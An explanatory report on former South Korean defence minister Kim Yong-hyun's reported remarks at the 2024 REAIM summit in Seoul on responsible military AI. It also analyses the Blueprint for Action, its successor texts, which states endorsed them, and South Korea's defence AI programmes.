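# Kim Yong-hyun and South Korea's position on responsible military AI, from the 2024 Seoul summit

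## Who was Kim Yong-hyun, and what did he say about military AI in Seoul?

Kim Yong-hyun is a retired South Korean general who served as minister of national defence under President Yoon Suk Yeol from 6 September to 5 December 2024. Three days after taking office, he gave the welcoming remarks at the Seoul summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), one of a series of meetings where governments, companies and researchers discuss how armed forces should use artificial intelligence. The summit ended with the Blueprint for Action, a non-binding document that 61 states supported. Kim resigned after Yoon's failed declaration of martial law that December. A court has since sentenced him to 30 years in prison for his part in it, one of several prison terms he has received, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's ex-defense minister sentenced to 3 years in prison* (2026).

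Kim's public record on AI consists mainly of a few sentences from the summit, whose English versions differ slightly, and an earlier wish to use technology to make up for a shortage of soldiers.

### Career and early statements on defence technology

Kim graduated from the Korea Military Academy in 1982 and served in the army until 2017. He led the Capital Defense Command, which guards Seoul, and later headed operations at the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's top military headquarters. He retired as a three-star lieutenant general and then advised Yoon on security during the presidential campaign, according to the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank.

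Kim's earliest reported views on AI date from that campaign. Korea Pro's *South Korea's next defense minister faces balancing loyalty and responsibility* (2024) reported that, as chairman of Yoon's defence policy committee, he advocated using AI and other advanced technology in military systems. He also wanted the forces to rely less on large numbers of troops, and proposed mixing conscripts with volunteers to cope with demographic change.

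Yoon made Kim head of the Presidential Security Service in May 2022 and nominated him as defence minister on 12 August 2024. The surprise reshuffle moved the sitting minister, Shin Won-sik, to national security adviser, according to the Korea Herald's *Yoon names new national security adviser, defense minister in surprise reshuffle*, carried by Daum. The REAIM summit was then four weeks away, so preparations had begun under another minister.

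The National Assembly questioned Kim on 2 September. In his opening statement, he promised an early move to unmanned combat systems and a smaller but stronger force, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Defense Minister Nominee Kim Yong-hyun*. Lawmakers instead pressed him on whether the government was planning martial law, his openness to South Korean nuclear weapons and the cost of moving the presidential office, The Korea Times (2024) reported. Neither account of the hearing mentions AI.

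The South Korean Ministry of National Defense's *Any provocation from North Korea will result in severe consequences* (2024) summarises Kim's inaugural speech on 6 September, in which he gave three priorities: better pay and conditions for soldiers, a dominant defence posture, and unmanned combat systems. He wanted more combat power from fewer troops and at lower cost, and he expected a high-technology defence industry to help the wider economy. Unmanned systems do not necessarily use AI, since a person on the ground may fly a drone and decide when it fires. AI makes it easier to run many such machines with few people, which is presumably part of the attraction, though Kim did not say so in either of the reported speeches.

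### What military AI covers

Military AI covers more than weapons. In a 2025 paper for the United Nations, the South Korean government listed decision-making, intelligence gathering, logistics, surveillance, and command and control. An intelligence unit might use software to sort through thousands of drone images and flag the few an analyst should look at. A supply officer might use it to predict which vehicles will soon need parts.

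Decision-support systems analyse data and suggest options to commanders, who make the decision. South Korea is building one into its joint command-and-control system (AKJCCS). APLN (2026), a network of security experts in the Asia-Pacific, describes a plan to add automated analysis of the battlefield, meant to reduce operators' workload and help commanders judge more accurately. The military hopes to have it working by 2029.

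An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. This includes a drone that searches an area and strikes whatever its software classifies as a tank, but not one that steers itself to a building, because its operator chose the target. In practice, autonomous weapons can differ little from decision support. A commander who has a few seconds to approve each target on a machine-made list formally makes every decision but may not examine any of the targets. Much of the diplomacy on military AI concerns this gap between formal approval and actual judgment, and whether states should promise human "involvement" or the stricter human "control".

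### From The Hague to Seoul

The Netherlands launched the REAIM series in The Hague in 2023, with South Korea as co-host. According to the Dutch government page *Towards responsible AI in military domain* (Netherlands and You, 2024), delegates from more than eighty countries attended, and the summit aimed to raise political awareness of military AI as a step towards international agreements. The United States and China were among the states that endorsed its "call to action". Lee (2024) described the call as modest and without legal commitment in the Reuters report *South Korea summit to target 'blueprint' for using AI in the military*. Diplomats call the format "1.5-track", meaning that officials meet with people from industry, universities and civil society. The format brings these groups together because private companies develop most of the technology, while governments decide on its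 military use.

The second summit took place at the Lotte Hotel in Seoul on 9 and 10 September 2024. South Korea's foreign and defence ministries organised it, with the Netherlands, Singapore, Kenya and the United Kingdom as co-hosts. The Netherlands, Singapore and Kenya sent their defence ministers, and Britain sent a senior official, according to the South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024 Opening Session* (2024). The United States and China attended again. Russia, which had invaded Ukraine, was again not invited, according to The Korea Times' *Global summit in Seoul calls for guardrails for military use of AI* (2024).

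Three plenary sessions covered, in turn, AI's effects on peace and security, ways to put responsible use into practice, and future governance. There were also 47 smaller sessions. The speakers on the first panel included Lee Young-soo, chief of staff of South Korea's air force, and Mike Baylor, chief digital and AI officer of the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin. Lee expected AI to change the battlefield ever faster after the wars in Ukraine and Gaza, and Baylor warned that it was hard for regulation to keep up.

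Korean companies exhibited in the hotel lobby during the summit, and a photograph in The Korea Times (2024) shows Kim and Foreign Minister Cho Tae-yul examining a model of Tenebris, an unmanned surface vessel from the shipbuilder HD Hyundai. In a meeting that day, Kim told the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, that their countries should cooperate so that AI is used in the right direction for building future military capabilities, and asked him to take an interest in South Korean weapons, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Kim Yong-hyun Holds Talks with Dutch and Singapore Defense Ministers*. He made the same sales pitch to Singapore's minister, Ng Eng Hen. Defence ministers of exporting countries routinely do this, and there is nothing improper in it, but it shows that Kim was interested in sales as well as norms.

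Sources differ on how many people attended. The defence ministry reported approximately 1,000 government officials from 90 countries, the Korea Times reported 2,000 participants, and Reuters reported about 2,000 registrations. After the event, the foreign ministry counted 1,952 participants from 96 countries, 38 of them at ministerial level, a figure that the Korea Herald published in Daum's *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024). *Minister for Defence Attends 2nd REAIM Summit* (2024), from Singapore's Ministry of Defence, and *Achievements and Challenges of the REAIM High-Level Summit*, a newspaper column by Song, a professor at the Korea National Diplomatic Academy, also give 96 countries. The foreign ministry's count is the most exact and probably the best. The figure of 1,000 seems to cover official delegates only.

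### The welcoming remarks

Cho opened the summit and Kim then welcomed the guests. No full text of Kim's remarks appears to be public in Korean or English, but five English accounts, two official and three from the press, report parts of them. *The military application of AI is a double-edged sword... requiring global cooperation* (2024), from South Korea's Ministry of National Defense, is a Korea Defense Daily article that the ministry issued as a press release. The foreign ministry only paraphrased Kim. The Asia Business Daily's *"Military Use of AI is a Double-Edged Sword"… Opening of REAIM Conference* (2024) quotes two sentences directly, and the Korea Times has the longest quotation.

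| Account | What can go wrong | What Kim called for |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea's Ministry of National Defense | "misuse", with "severe consequences" | a "balanced approach" and global cooperation |
| South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs | "abuse and misuse", with "unintended consequences" | "balanced understanding" and international cooperation |
| Lee (Reuters) | "damage from abuse" | nothing reported |
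| The Korea Times | "harm if misused" | "thorough standards and norms"; adherence to ethical standards |
| The Asia Business Daily | "harm through misuse" | "thorough standards and norms" |

All five renderings include the double-edged sword. Kim argued that AI greatly improves what armed forces can do but can also do damage, which is true of explosives and aircraft too. The renderings differ in how they describe the risk. "Abuse" suggests intent to harm, while "misuse" can also describe an honest mistake, such as trusting a system in untested conditions. A common Korean compound, *onamyong*, covers both, so the difference may come from the translators and not from Kim. "Unintended consequences", which appears only in the foreign ministry's version, is broader still, since a system can produce them even when its users follow every instruction.

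Kim said that in the war between Russia and Ukraine, an AI-equipped Ukrainian drone had "functioned as David's slingshot", an image of a small army beating a giant with a cheap and clever weapon. Lee explained that Ukraine was fielding such drones in the hope of overcoming signal jamming and flying them in larger groups. Only the Reuters report includes Kim's remark, and it wrongly places the first REAIM summit in Amsterdam. There is still little reason to doubt the remark, because the error is in background material and Reuters quoted Kim directly from a speech given that day.

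The comparison fits what Kim had told the National Assembly a week earlier about getting more strength out of fewer troops. It also gives a real example of the sword's first edge, from a war then under way, while the reported passages include no example of the second. Neither ministry kept the line in its English account, and the reason is unclear. It may have been cut for length, or a reference to one side's success in a current war may have seemed awkward in a text about common rules.

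The two Korean newspapers report, in almost the same words, Kim's call for the world to establish thorough standards and norms for the military use of AI. The Korea Times adds a pledge that the defence ministry would work with other countries to see that ethical standards are "strictly adhered" to when armed forces apply AI. This is the firmest language anyone attributes to Kim, and it is missing from his own ministry's English account, where he asks for balance and cooperation instead. He therefore sounds more cautious in the ministry's account than in the newspapers. The passages do not contradict each other, and most likely Kim said all of it and each writer picked a part.

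The two ministries' accounts have a smaller difference over Kim's call for balance. In the defence ministry's account, he asked for a balanced *approach* to responsible use, which concerns how armed forces act, while in the foreign ministry's he asked for balanced *understanding*, which concerns what people know. Cho also used the phrase "balanced understanding" in his speech that morning, and the foreign ministry's staff may have changed Kim's wording to match their minister's.

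It is hard to tell how much of this was Kim's own thinking. Song writes that the two ministries prepared the summit jointly at every stage and presented a unified message. A minister in his first week would normally read out a text that officials had drafted, and the pledge on ethical standards was worded as the ministry's rather than his own.

### The keynote of 10 September

According to South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024), Kim gave a keynote speech the next day at the ministerial roundtable, which Cho chaired and where representatives of more than 90 states set out their priorities, concerns and hopes for cooperation. The speech was probably the more substantial of his two, but neither its text nor any quotation from it appears to be public. The Korea Herald's report on the day quotes Brekelmans and the Kenyan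 defence minister, Soipan Tuya, at some length, but mentions Kim only in the caption of a group photograph.

### What Cho Tae-yul added

The foreign ministry published Cho's speeches in full, and they are far more specific. In *Opening Remarks by H.E. Cho Tae-yul*, Cho (2024) set the summit three tasks: assessment, application and anchoring governance.

Cho used "assessment" to mean a shared view of how AI affects international security, from which states could derive "minimum guardrails". His examples were that AI must not help weapons of mass destruction to spread, must not undermine international peace, and must never threaten human civilisation. Only the rule on weapons of mass destruction is narrow enough to guide a decision.

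On application, he asked what "responsible" means in practice and proposed measures a defence ministry could adopt. They included legal review, in which lawyers check that a system complies with international law, and a mechanism to stop autonomous weapons from making life-and-death decisions "without appropriate human oversight". He also wanted safeguards against misuse, the only point his list shares with Kim's warning. On governance, he called for rules that can change as quickly as the technology, and he argued that states could not write them alone. He noted that states had adopted the Geneva Conventions 75 years earlier, after the world wars, and urged his audience to act before the catastrophe this time.

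Cho warned of the dangers again at the evening reception, saying in his *Welcome Remarks by H.E. Cho Tae-yul* (2024) that AI's impact on military affairs could be devastating "if unchecked". In his *Closing Remarks by H.E. Cho Tae-yul* (2024), he listed the risks of unintended escalation in a conflict, failures caused by biased algorithms or systems, and AI that departs from what humans intended. He contrasted these risks with the benefits of greater precision, less harm to civilians and more efficient peacekeeping.

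The comparison is somewhat unfair to Kim. Cho's three speeches are available in full, while Kim's two survive only as a few sentences and a mention. Negotiating norms is also a foreign minister's job, and welcome speeches are short and ceremonial. Still, the defence minister's forces would buy and use these systems, and Kim's reported remarks leave open the points that matter most to them.

### What Kim left undefined

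A commander who turns a targeting system on civilians has clearly misused it. It is less clear whether an officer misuses a system by accepting a wrong recommendation because the system has been right a hundred times before. Two opposing systems that react to each other and escalate a border incident may both be working as designed, with nobody misusing them. Most of the risks in Cho's closing speech are of this last kind. If Kim warned only about misuse, as four of the five accounts report, his warning did not cover those risks, and a ministry could address it with better training and stricter orders, without changing the machines.

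Kim did not say whose standards he had in mind either, though an unnamed senior South Korean official told Lee that the summit's principles would reflect those of NATO, the United States and other countries. Kim also did not say who would judge whether an army had followed the principles. A state's own military lawyers might do it, or an international body, or nobody outside the chain of command. These arrangements would differ considerably in cost for a country that develops military AI systems and hopes to export them.

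Human control does not appear in any of the five accounts of Kim's welcoming remarks. Cho asked for "appropriate" oversight without defining the word, and Brekelmans told the roundtable that a lack of human judgment and control was among the fundamental questions AI raises for states. Kim's own example of what AI can do for an army, Ukraine's drones, shows why a definition is needed. Jamming cuts the radio link between a drone and its operator. Software that lets the drone carry on is very useful to the weaker side in a war, but it operates when the operator can no longer see what the drone sees or call it back. One could argue that the operator exercised enough control by choosing the target before the link failed, or that a person must be able to stop the attack until the end. Under the second view, the drone would have to break off when jammed and would lose much of its value. The reported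 remarks do not indicate which view Kim took.

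## What does the Blueprint for Action ask of states, and who supported it?

The non-binding Blueprint for Action asks states to keep people responsible for what military AI does, to obey international law when they use it, and to continue discussing further rules. REAIM (2024) addressed it to companies, universities and civil society as well as governments, and most of its 20 paragraphs invite them to "affirm", "recognize" or "stress" something. Only three paragraphs open with "commit", and they commit states to more dialogue and more cooperation on building expertise. The word "must" appears only in the two passages on obeying the law, which already binds states.

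### The three parts of the text

Paragraphs 1 to 6 concern international peace and security. States affirm that military AI should not undermine stability, and they recognise benefits such as greater precision, support for peacekeeping and better monitoring of arms-control agreements. The risks they list go beyond Kim's reported warning about misuse and include design flaws, biased data, arms races, miscalculation and a lower threshold for starting a conflict. Paragraph 4 lists five uses that need particular attention: weapons, decision-support systems for combat, cyber operations, electronic warfare and information operations. Paragraph 5 covers weapons of mass destruction. Under paragraph 6, states should keep harmful military AI away from "irresponsible actors" without denying anyone the civilian benefits, a condition presumably meant to reassure countries that fear export controls.

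The second part, paragraphs 7 to 12, deals with putting responsible use into practice. Its core is paragraph 9, which has six principles:

- (a) AI applications should be ethical and centred on people.
- (b) Armed forces must use AI in line with national and international law.
- (c) Humans remain responsible and accountable, and responsibility "can never be transferred to machines".
- (d) Safeguards should make systems reliable and reduce malfunctions, bias and unintended consequences.
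- (e) "Appropriate human involvement" has to continue in the development, deployment and use of AI.
- (f) Personnel should be able to understand, explain, trace and trust what a system produces.

Principle (c) is the firmest. States that endorse the Blueprint give up the excuse that software was to blame for an unlawful attack, though they do not say which human is responsible instead. If an army could use that excuse, nobody would answer for the attack, because nobody can court-martial a program or make it pay compensation. Principle (a) adds the least, since no government would describe its own systems as unethical.

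The practical measures in paragraphs 10 and 11 are weaker than they look. Paragraph 10 lists testing, national oversight, continuous monitoring and training, but states commit only to discussing how to develop such measures. Paragraph 11 encourages "effective legal review procedures" and exchanges of good practice. Paragraph 12 adds that work on responsible AI can run in parallel with research and development and does not hamper it, which is optimistic, because a legal review that could never delay or stop a system would have little point.

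Paragraphs 13 to 20 cover future governance. States call for a shared understanding of the technology, discussions open to countries at different stages of adopting it, and help for developing countries to take part. They agree to discuss data further, and in paragraph 18 they call for a "flexible, balanced, and realistic approach" that can keep pace with the technology. In paragraph 19 they list the other diplomatic initiatives on the subject and ask that these complement one another. In the last paragraph they call responsible military AI "a task of generations" and ask for young people to be involved. Song traces this to a tabletop exercise at the summit, in which young participants worked through scenarios of military AI use.

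### Control over nuclear weapons and other force

Paragraph 5 calls it "especially crucial" to maintain "human control and involvement" in all actions critical to informing and executing a decision to use nuclear weapons. For force in general, paragraph 9(e) requires only "appropriate human involvement". It mentions control indirectly, saying that states should have "appropriate measures that relate to" human judgement and control.

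If an officer sent an autonomous drone to destroy any tanks it found in a valley, the government could argue that the officer's involvement was appropriate because no civilians lived there. Another government could require a person to approve every strike. Both would be acting consistently with the Blueprint, which therefore does not rule out autonomous weapons. Letting software decide on a nuclear launch, however, would contradict paragraph 5. That paragraph also covers earlier steps, such as judging whether a radar signal is an incoming missile, because it includes the word "informing".

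Even the nuclear sentence does not specify which actions are "critical". *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI–nuclear nexus* (2025), published by SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, describes the same problem in the wider debate, where states broadly agree on human control but have not defined which actions it covers. A nuclear power could let software discard most of its satellite images before any analyst sees them and claim that this step was not critical.

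### A targeting system under the six principles

Decision-support systems for targeting are already in use. According to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots, Israel used one in Gaza to suggest people to strike, and the United States has used such systems to identify military objects in Iraq and Syria. Pearson, in *Military AI and the limits of multilateralism*, writes that military AI can now propose or carry out strikes in seconds.

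A system could combine phone records with drone footage and give an officer a list of suspected fighters, each with a score. Suppose the officer approves forty names in an hour, or one every 90 seconds, and one of them is a shopkeeper who bought a fighter's old phone. He would then be killed in a strike.

Under principle (b), the law applies as it would if a human analyst had drawn up the list, so the attackers had to take care to distinguish fighters from civilians. Under principle (c), the army cannot blame the death on the software. But it could hold responsible the officer, the commander who wanted forty names an hour, the official who bought the system, or the engineer who decided what score made someone a suspect. The Blueprint leaves that choice to each state, and a state could in practice divide responsibility among so many people that nobody faces consequences.

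Principle (d) calls for safeguards against malfunction and bias but sets no maximum error rate and doesn't specify who should do the testing. Each government decides what counts as appropriate involvement under principle (e), so 90 seconds of attention could satisfy it. Principle (f) would help most here, because an officer who could trace the score to a single phone might have asked who owned it now. But it oddly calls for personnel to be able to "trust" the output, when too much trust is how the shopkeeper's name got through. Presumably this means trust justified by testing.

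### What changed after The Hague

The Call to Action that REAIM (2023) issued in The Hague has 25 paragraphs. The first 16 mostly record what its supporters recognise or see a need for, and the rest invite states to write national strategies, researchers to study the technology and companies to share good practice. The Seoul Blueprint adds nuclear weapons, weapons of mass destruction and legal reviews, none of which the Call to Action mentions. It also uses the phrase "human control", whereas the 2023 text uses only "human oversight". The language on responsibility is firmer too. In 2023, states promised to "work to ensure" that humans remain responsible for decisions, while the Blueprint simply states that humans remain responsible.

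The Blueprint is weaker than the 2023 Call to Action in some respects. The Call to Action asked for human oversight "bearing in mind human limitations due to constraints in time and capacities", and the Blueprint has no equivalent. It also lacks the earlier warning that adopting AI prematurely, without enough testing, may cause inadvertent harm. On data, the 2023 text called for adequate protection and quality controls from the early design phase, whereas in Seoul states only acknowledged that they need to discuss such mechanisms further.

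Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, presented the Blueprint as a move from shared understanding towards action. According to Lee, in *Sixty countries endorse 'blueprint' for AI use in military; China opts out*, he said this included laying out what kind of risk assessments states should make. The Blueprint, however, calls for risk reduction and testing without describing any particular assessment.

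### Support and China's refusal

South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs counted 61 supporting states, including the United States and Ukraine. Forces News' *China opts out as 60 countries agree on the responsible military use* also names Britain, France and Germany. The United States, Britain and France, all nuclear powers, therefore accepted the sentence on nuclear weapons. The total later rose slightly, with HCSS (2025), a think tank in The Hague, listing 63 signatories for the Blueprint and 58 for the Call to Action.

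Lee reported that roughly 30 states sent a government representative to Seoul but did not endorse the text. China was one of them. So were India and Israel, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI* (2024). In South-East Asia, only Singapore, Brunei and the Philippines had endorsed it by January 2025.

China's refusal was a change from 2023, when it endorsed the Call to Action. Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* counted 57 states behind that document, including every permanent member of the UN Security Council except Russia. Chinese officials did not explain the change at the time. When a Chinese broadcaster asked about the summit at the foreign ministry's briefing the next day, spokesperson Mao Ning listed China's principles, such as prudence, "agile governance"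 and multilateralism, but did not mention the Blueprint, according to the ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on September 11, 2024* (2024). The state newspaper Global Times complained in *Chinese delegation elaborates on China's principles of AI governance at summit* (2024) that Reuters and others had "hyped" the refusal, but it neither denied the refusal nor gave a reason for it.

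The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada offers two explanations. China may want to avoid constraints in its military competition with the United States, or it may prefer UN-led frameworks to ones it regards as Western. Chinese statements support the second explanation. The Chinese government's *中国根据联大第 79/239(2024)号决议就人工智能军事应用机遇和挑战问题提交的文件*, a submission to the UN on military AI, calls for a UN role and universal participation. It also calls on major powers not to use AI to seek absolute military superiority. This demand is presumably aimed at Washington, and it does not appear in the Blueprint.

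The venue cannot be the whole explanation, however. China already recommended working through the UN in 2023, according to Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge 'responsible' use of military artificial intelligence*, but it still signed in The Hague. Its stated principles also conflict little with the Blueprint's. Fudan University's *Chinese Ambassador for Disarmament Affairs Shen Jian Addresses UN Informal Exchanges* (2026) reports that Shen called in June 2026 for all relevant weapon systems to remain under human control at all times. Taken literally, that is stricter than paragraph 9(e), though much depends on which systems are "relevant".

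The sentence on nuclear weapons was probably not the main obstacle for China either. Two months after the Seoul summit, the Chinese and American leaders agreed in Lima that humans, not AI, should decide on the use of nuclear weapons. Still, China may accept a statement agreed directly with the United States but refuse a similar one from a summit run by other countries.

### Is a voluntary text enough?

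Manoj Harjani, a researcher at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies (RSIS) in Singapore, welcomed the Blueprint as a step towards norms but argued that it would achieve little unless countries paid to carry it out. His commentary, *The REAIM "Blueprint for Action" Needs Skin in the Game* (RSIS, 2025), notes that the text has no guidance on implementation and no institution supporting it. He proposed working groups on particular issues, each led by one of the summit's five co-hosts. He also suggested that supporting states fund the Global Commission, an expert body that the Netherlands set up after the first summit, and make regular use of the regional workshops held to prepare for the Seoul summit. He thought governments might be more willing to fund regional work because they have more influence over it.

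States need money to conduct legal reviews. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires its parties to determine whether a new weapon, or a new means or method of warfare, would be unlawful. Harjani points out that few countries have the capacity to do this, that the protocol does not prescribe how, and that AI is harder to examine than a missile because it is a general-purpose technology. The system that picked out the shopkeeper does not fire anything, so a government could claim that it was only office software and skip the review.

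The argument for a modest text is that more countries will take part. Giacomo Persi Paoli of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research told Lee that moving "too fast, too soon" carried a very high risk that many countries would not engage, and he called the Blueprint an incremental step. Song also approves of its openness to countries with different security environments. Paragraph 18 makes the same argument in diplomatic language, and paragraph 12 reassures armed forces that signing will not slow their programmes. The argument has some merit, because a strict treaty would not restrain the main military powers if they ignored it.

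It is a weak reply to Harjani, though. Working groups and money for lawyers would not make the Blueprint any more binding, and countries that feared new obligations could have stayed out of the groups.

### A Coruña and "Pathways to Action"

The third REAIM summit took place in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026, after a delay from the second half of 2025. Its outcome document, "Pathways to Action", has 28 paragraphs. Like the Blueprint, it is non-binding, but it is more practical. It asks states to assess risks before they deploy a system and to update the assessment as conditions change. It also asks them to test systems for defined uses, keep audit trails, report incidents and train operators before operational use. It suggests that each country appoint an official such as a "Chief Responsible AI Officer". It also asks states to "conduct" legal reviews of AI-enabled weapons, whereas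 the Blueprint only encouraged the development of review procedures.

Two paragraphs apply directly to the targeting example. Paragraph 10 makes states and individuals accountable for omissions as well as actions and warns against "accountability gaps". Under paragraph 12, decision-support systems should "support, not replace" human judgement, and the degree of human involvement should depend on factors that include training and fatigue. This restores the concern with human limits that the Blueprint had dropped. An army following the new text would have a record of how the shopkeeper got on the list and would find it harder to defend forty approvals an hour, but it would still set the minimum time per name itself.

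The new text drops the nuclear sentence. It does not mention nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction, and the phrase "human control" does not appear. Harjani and Mei Ching Liu, in RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), find the omission unsurprising because nuclear powers do not want conditions on how they deploy their arsenals. They note that every nuclear-armed state opposed or abstained on a 2025 UN resolution about the risks of AI in this area. This reluctance explains well why the summit did not take up the Global Commission's proposal for a legally binding agreement on human control over nuclear use, but less well why states dropped a non-binding sentence that the United States, Britain and France had accepted 17 months earlier. The new text explicitly builds on the Blueprint and does not withdraw it.

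| | Call to Action, 2023 | Blueprint for Action, 2024 | Pathways to Action, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human role in general | "human oversight" | "appropriate human involvement" | involvement suited to the context; AI supports judgement |
| Nuclear weapons | no mention | "human control and involvement" | no mention |
| Legal reviews | no mention | develop procedures | conduct reviews of AI-enabled weapons |
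| Supporting states | 57, later 58 | 61, later 63 | 35, later 45 |
| United States | yes | yes | no |
| China | yes | no | no |

Of the 85 countries that attended, 35 signed on the day, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), a Reuters report. The report also wrongly states that China stayed out of the 2023 text. Harjani and Liu counted 40 signatories later that month. By July 2026, the list in *A Coruña Declaration* (2026), from Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, had 45. They include South Korea, its four co-hosts of the Seoul summit, and three nuclear powers (Britain, France and Pakistan). About two thirds are European.

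The fall in support gives Persi Paoli's warning some backing. Yasmin Afina, who advised on the process, told Reuters that some countries were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. Brekelmans described a "prisoner's dilemma", in which governments want responsible limits but fear restricting themselves while their adversaries do not. But support might well have fallen even if the text had been vaguer, because the political situation had also changed since Seoul. Delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and its European allies made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. Even before the summit, Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)* described Washington as unlikely to drive the discussions as it had before.

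Harjani and Liu doubted in February whether there would be a fourth summit. Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026) reports that Kenya has since announced it will host one in Nairobi in April 2027. Russia calls the summit process "destructive" and an attempt by a few countries to impose ready-made solutions on the rest. The United States has been less hostile to REAIM than to a UN role in governing AI, so there is some chance it will sign again.

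## What did South Korea's defence ministry do with AI and drones under Kim?

Under Kim, the ministry mostly continued an AI programme that others had started. Its main new step was agreeing with the United States in October 2024 to set up a joint committee on defence technology. Kim was in office for 90 days, too short to develop or buy a weapon system. His most consequential decision about drones concerned a secret operation that sent them to Pyongyang, for which two courts have convicted him, to provoke North Korea and create a pretext for martial law. No one has reported that the operation involved AI.

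### Defense Innovation 4.0

Kim inherited Defense Innovation 4.0, a reform plan from 2022, Yoon's first year in office. According to the Ministry of National Defense's *Defense Innovation 4.0*, the "4.0" refers both to the "fourth industrial revolution", a popular label for technologies such as AI, robotics and big data, and to the plan being the fourth major defence reform since 1988. The plan covers defences against North Korea's nuclear weapons and missiles, military strategy, advanced forces built around AI, the structure and training of the armed forces, and how the military develops and buys equipment.

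The plan responds to North Korea's arsenal and to the falling number of young men South Korea can conscript. The Ministry of National Defense expects to solve the shortage of conscripts with a smaller force that uses crewed and uncrewed systems together. It also hopes that combat robots will reduce casualties in a war and that defence technology will become a source of economic growth.

*Mapping South Korea's Defence Industrialisation in the Age of Smart Technologies* (Sharma, 2025) traces these ideas through several reforms that predate Yoon's government. A plan from the 2000s aimed to replace manpower with technology and shrink the forces in stages by 2020. President Moon Jae-in's Defence Reform 2.0 then named the population problem and new technology among its three main challenges. Kim told the National Assembly that he wanted a smaller but stronger force, an aim that governments of both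 left and right had held for almost twenty years.

The plan relies heavily on manned-unmanned teaming, in which crewed vehicles, ships or aircraft operate as one force with drones or robots. For example, a tank crew could use a small drone's camera to look over a ridge before driving into view, or a robot could enter a minefield ahead of soldiers.

If each machine has its own operator, teaming people with machines moves them out of danger but does not reduce the number needed. To need fewer people, each operator has to run several machines while software steers, searches and does some of the identification. An operator supervising ten drones can give each one an average of six seconds of attention per minute. The military wants AI partly because it is short of soldiers, but the same shortage means that human supervision of the AI will probably be limited.

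The ministry's report to parliament on 8 August 2024, four days before Yoon nominated Kim, shows how far the work had progressed under his predecessor, Shin Won-sik. According to Publicnow's *Main content of the Defense Ministry's report* (2024), the ministry was building AI-based manned-unmanned teaming and a system for operations in space, cyberspace and the electromagnetic spectrum. To field the teamed systems sooner, it planned to adopt a Korean version of the "modular open systems approach" (K-MOSA). Equipment from different makers uses common connections, so an army can replace a drone's camera or software without redesigning the aircraft. This suits AI, which becomes outdated much faster than a vehicle. It also complicates legal review and testing, since the software in service may no longer be the version lawyers and engineers approved.

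Korea Pro reported that the army was already testing AI-based technology that year at outposts and guard posts of its 5th Division, beside the Demilitarized Zone between the two Koreas. The division's area includes both mountains and flat ground, which gives the software varied data to learn from.

### The Defense AI Center and the missing rules

The ministry opened its Defense AI Center on 1 April 2024, five months before Kim took office. Shin and the science minister, Lee Jong-ho, attended the ceremony at the Agency for Defense Development, the state weapons research body in Daejeon, The Korea Times reported. The centre had a staff of 110 private researchers and military personnel, according to CGTN's *ROK sets up research center on defense artificial intelligence* (2024). They were to work on manned-unmanned teaming, software that helps commanders follow events on a battlefield, and military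 uses of civilian AI.

The centre also supports the ministry's AI policy and strategy, Publicnow reports. Officials writing policy can therefore easily consult the people who understand the technology best, but this also means that developers help shape the policy for their own systems.

The ministry planned to introduce AI gradually, first for recognition, then for judgement, and finally for decisions. A first-stage system might detect a person near a border fence, and a second-stage system might estimate whether that person is a soldier or a farmer. Human control becomes an issue at the third stage, especially if the software would carry out a response rather than only recommend one.

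Rules for these later stages are hard to find. South Korea's Ministry of National Defense lists "legal and institutional basis related to defense AI" among the tasks of Defense Innovation 4.0, alongside the AI centre and powerful computing infrastructure. It gives a date only for the centre (2024), and its outline of the task includes no rules on ethics or reliability. The "legal basis" could mean safeguards or, just as plausibly, permission to share data and spend money.

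The country's general AI law does not fill the gap because, as Sharma notes, the government made an exception to it on national security grounds. Any binding domestic standards specific to military AI would therefore probably have to come from the ministry or a separate law. This makes it difficult to assess Kim's pledge in Seoul that his ministry would ensure strict adherence to ethical standards.

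### Kim's visit to Washington

Kim's clearest personal involvement with AI policy after the summit came on 29 October 2024, when he visited the US Naval Sea Systems Command during a trip to Washington. The command builds and maintains the US Navy's ships. Kim went to learn about a project to operate crewed and uncrewed vessels as one fleet, and he discussed cooperation on advanced defence technology and AI, according to MLex's *South Korean defense chief stresses cooperation with US in defense technology, AI* (2024).

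The next day he met the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, for the two countries' annual Security Consultative Meeting. They decided to create a Defense Science and Technology Executive Committee before the end of the year, in which a South Korean vice minister and an American under secretary would set priorities for joint research. U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's *56th Security Consultative Meeting Joint Communique* (2024) calls autonomy, AI and crewed-uncrewed teaming "particularly vital" to the goals of Defense Innovation 4.0. The two men also wanted to look for joint work under the advanced military technology pillar (Pillar II) of AUKUS, the pact between Australia, Britain and the United States.

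At the press briefing afterwards, Kim said through an interpreter that the committee would "explore the application of cutting-edge science and technology in the defense sector", quoted in DefenseScoop's *U.S., South Korea move to enhance their militaries' technology partnerships* (2024). The statement is very general and does not mention AI by name.

The two sides agreed to create the committee, and it is unclear whose idea it was. The communiqué credits Kim personally with one proposal, to host a defence science and technology conference in 2025, which the committee could use to choose its projects. These two plans are the only new AI-related steps that can be confidently tied to him, and both were arrangements for further talks. Kim resigned five weeks later, before the committee's deadline and the planned conference.

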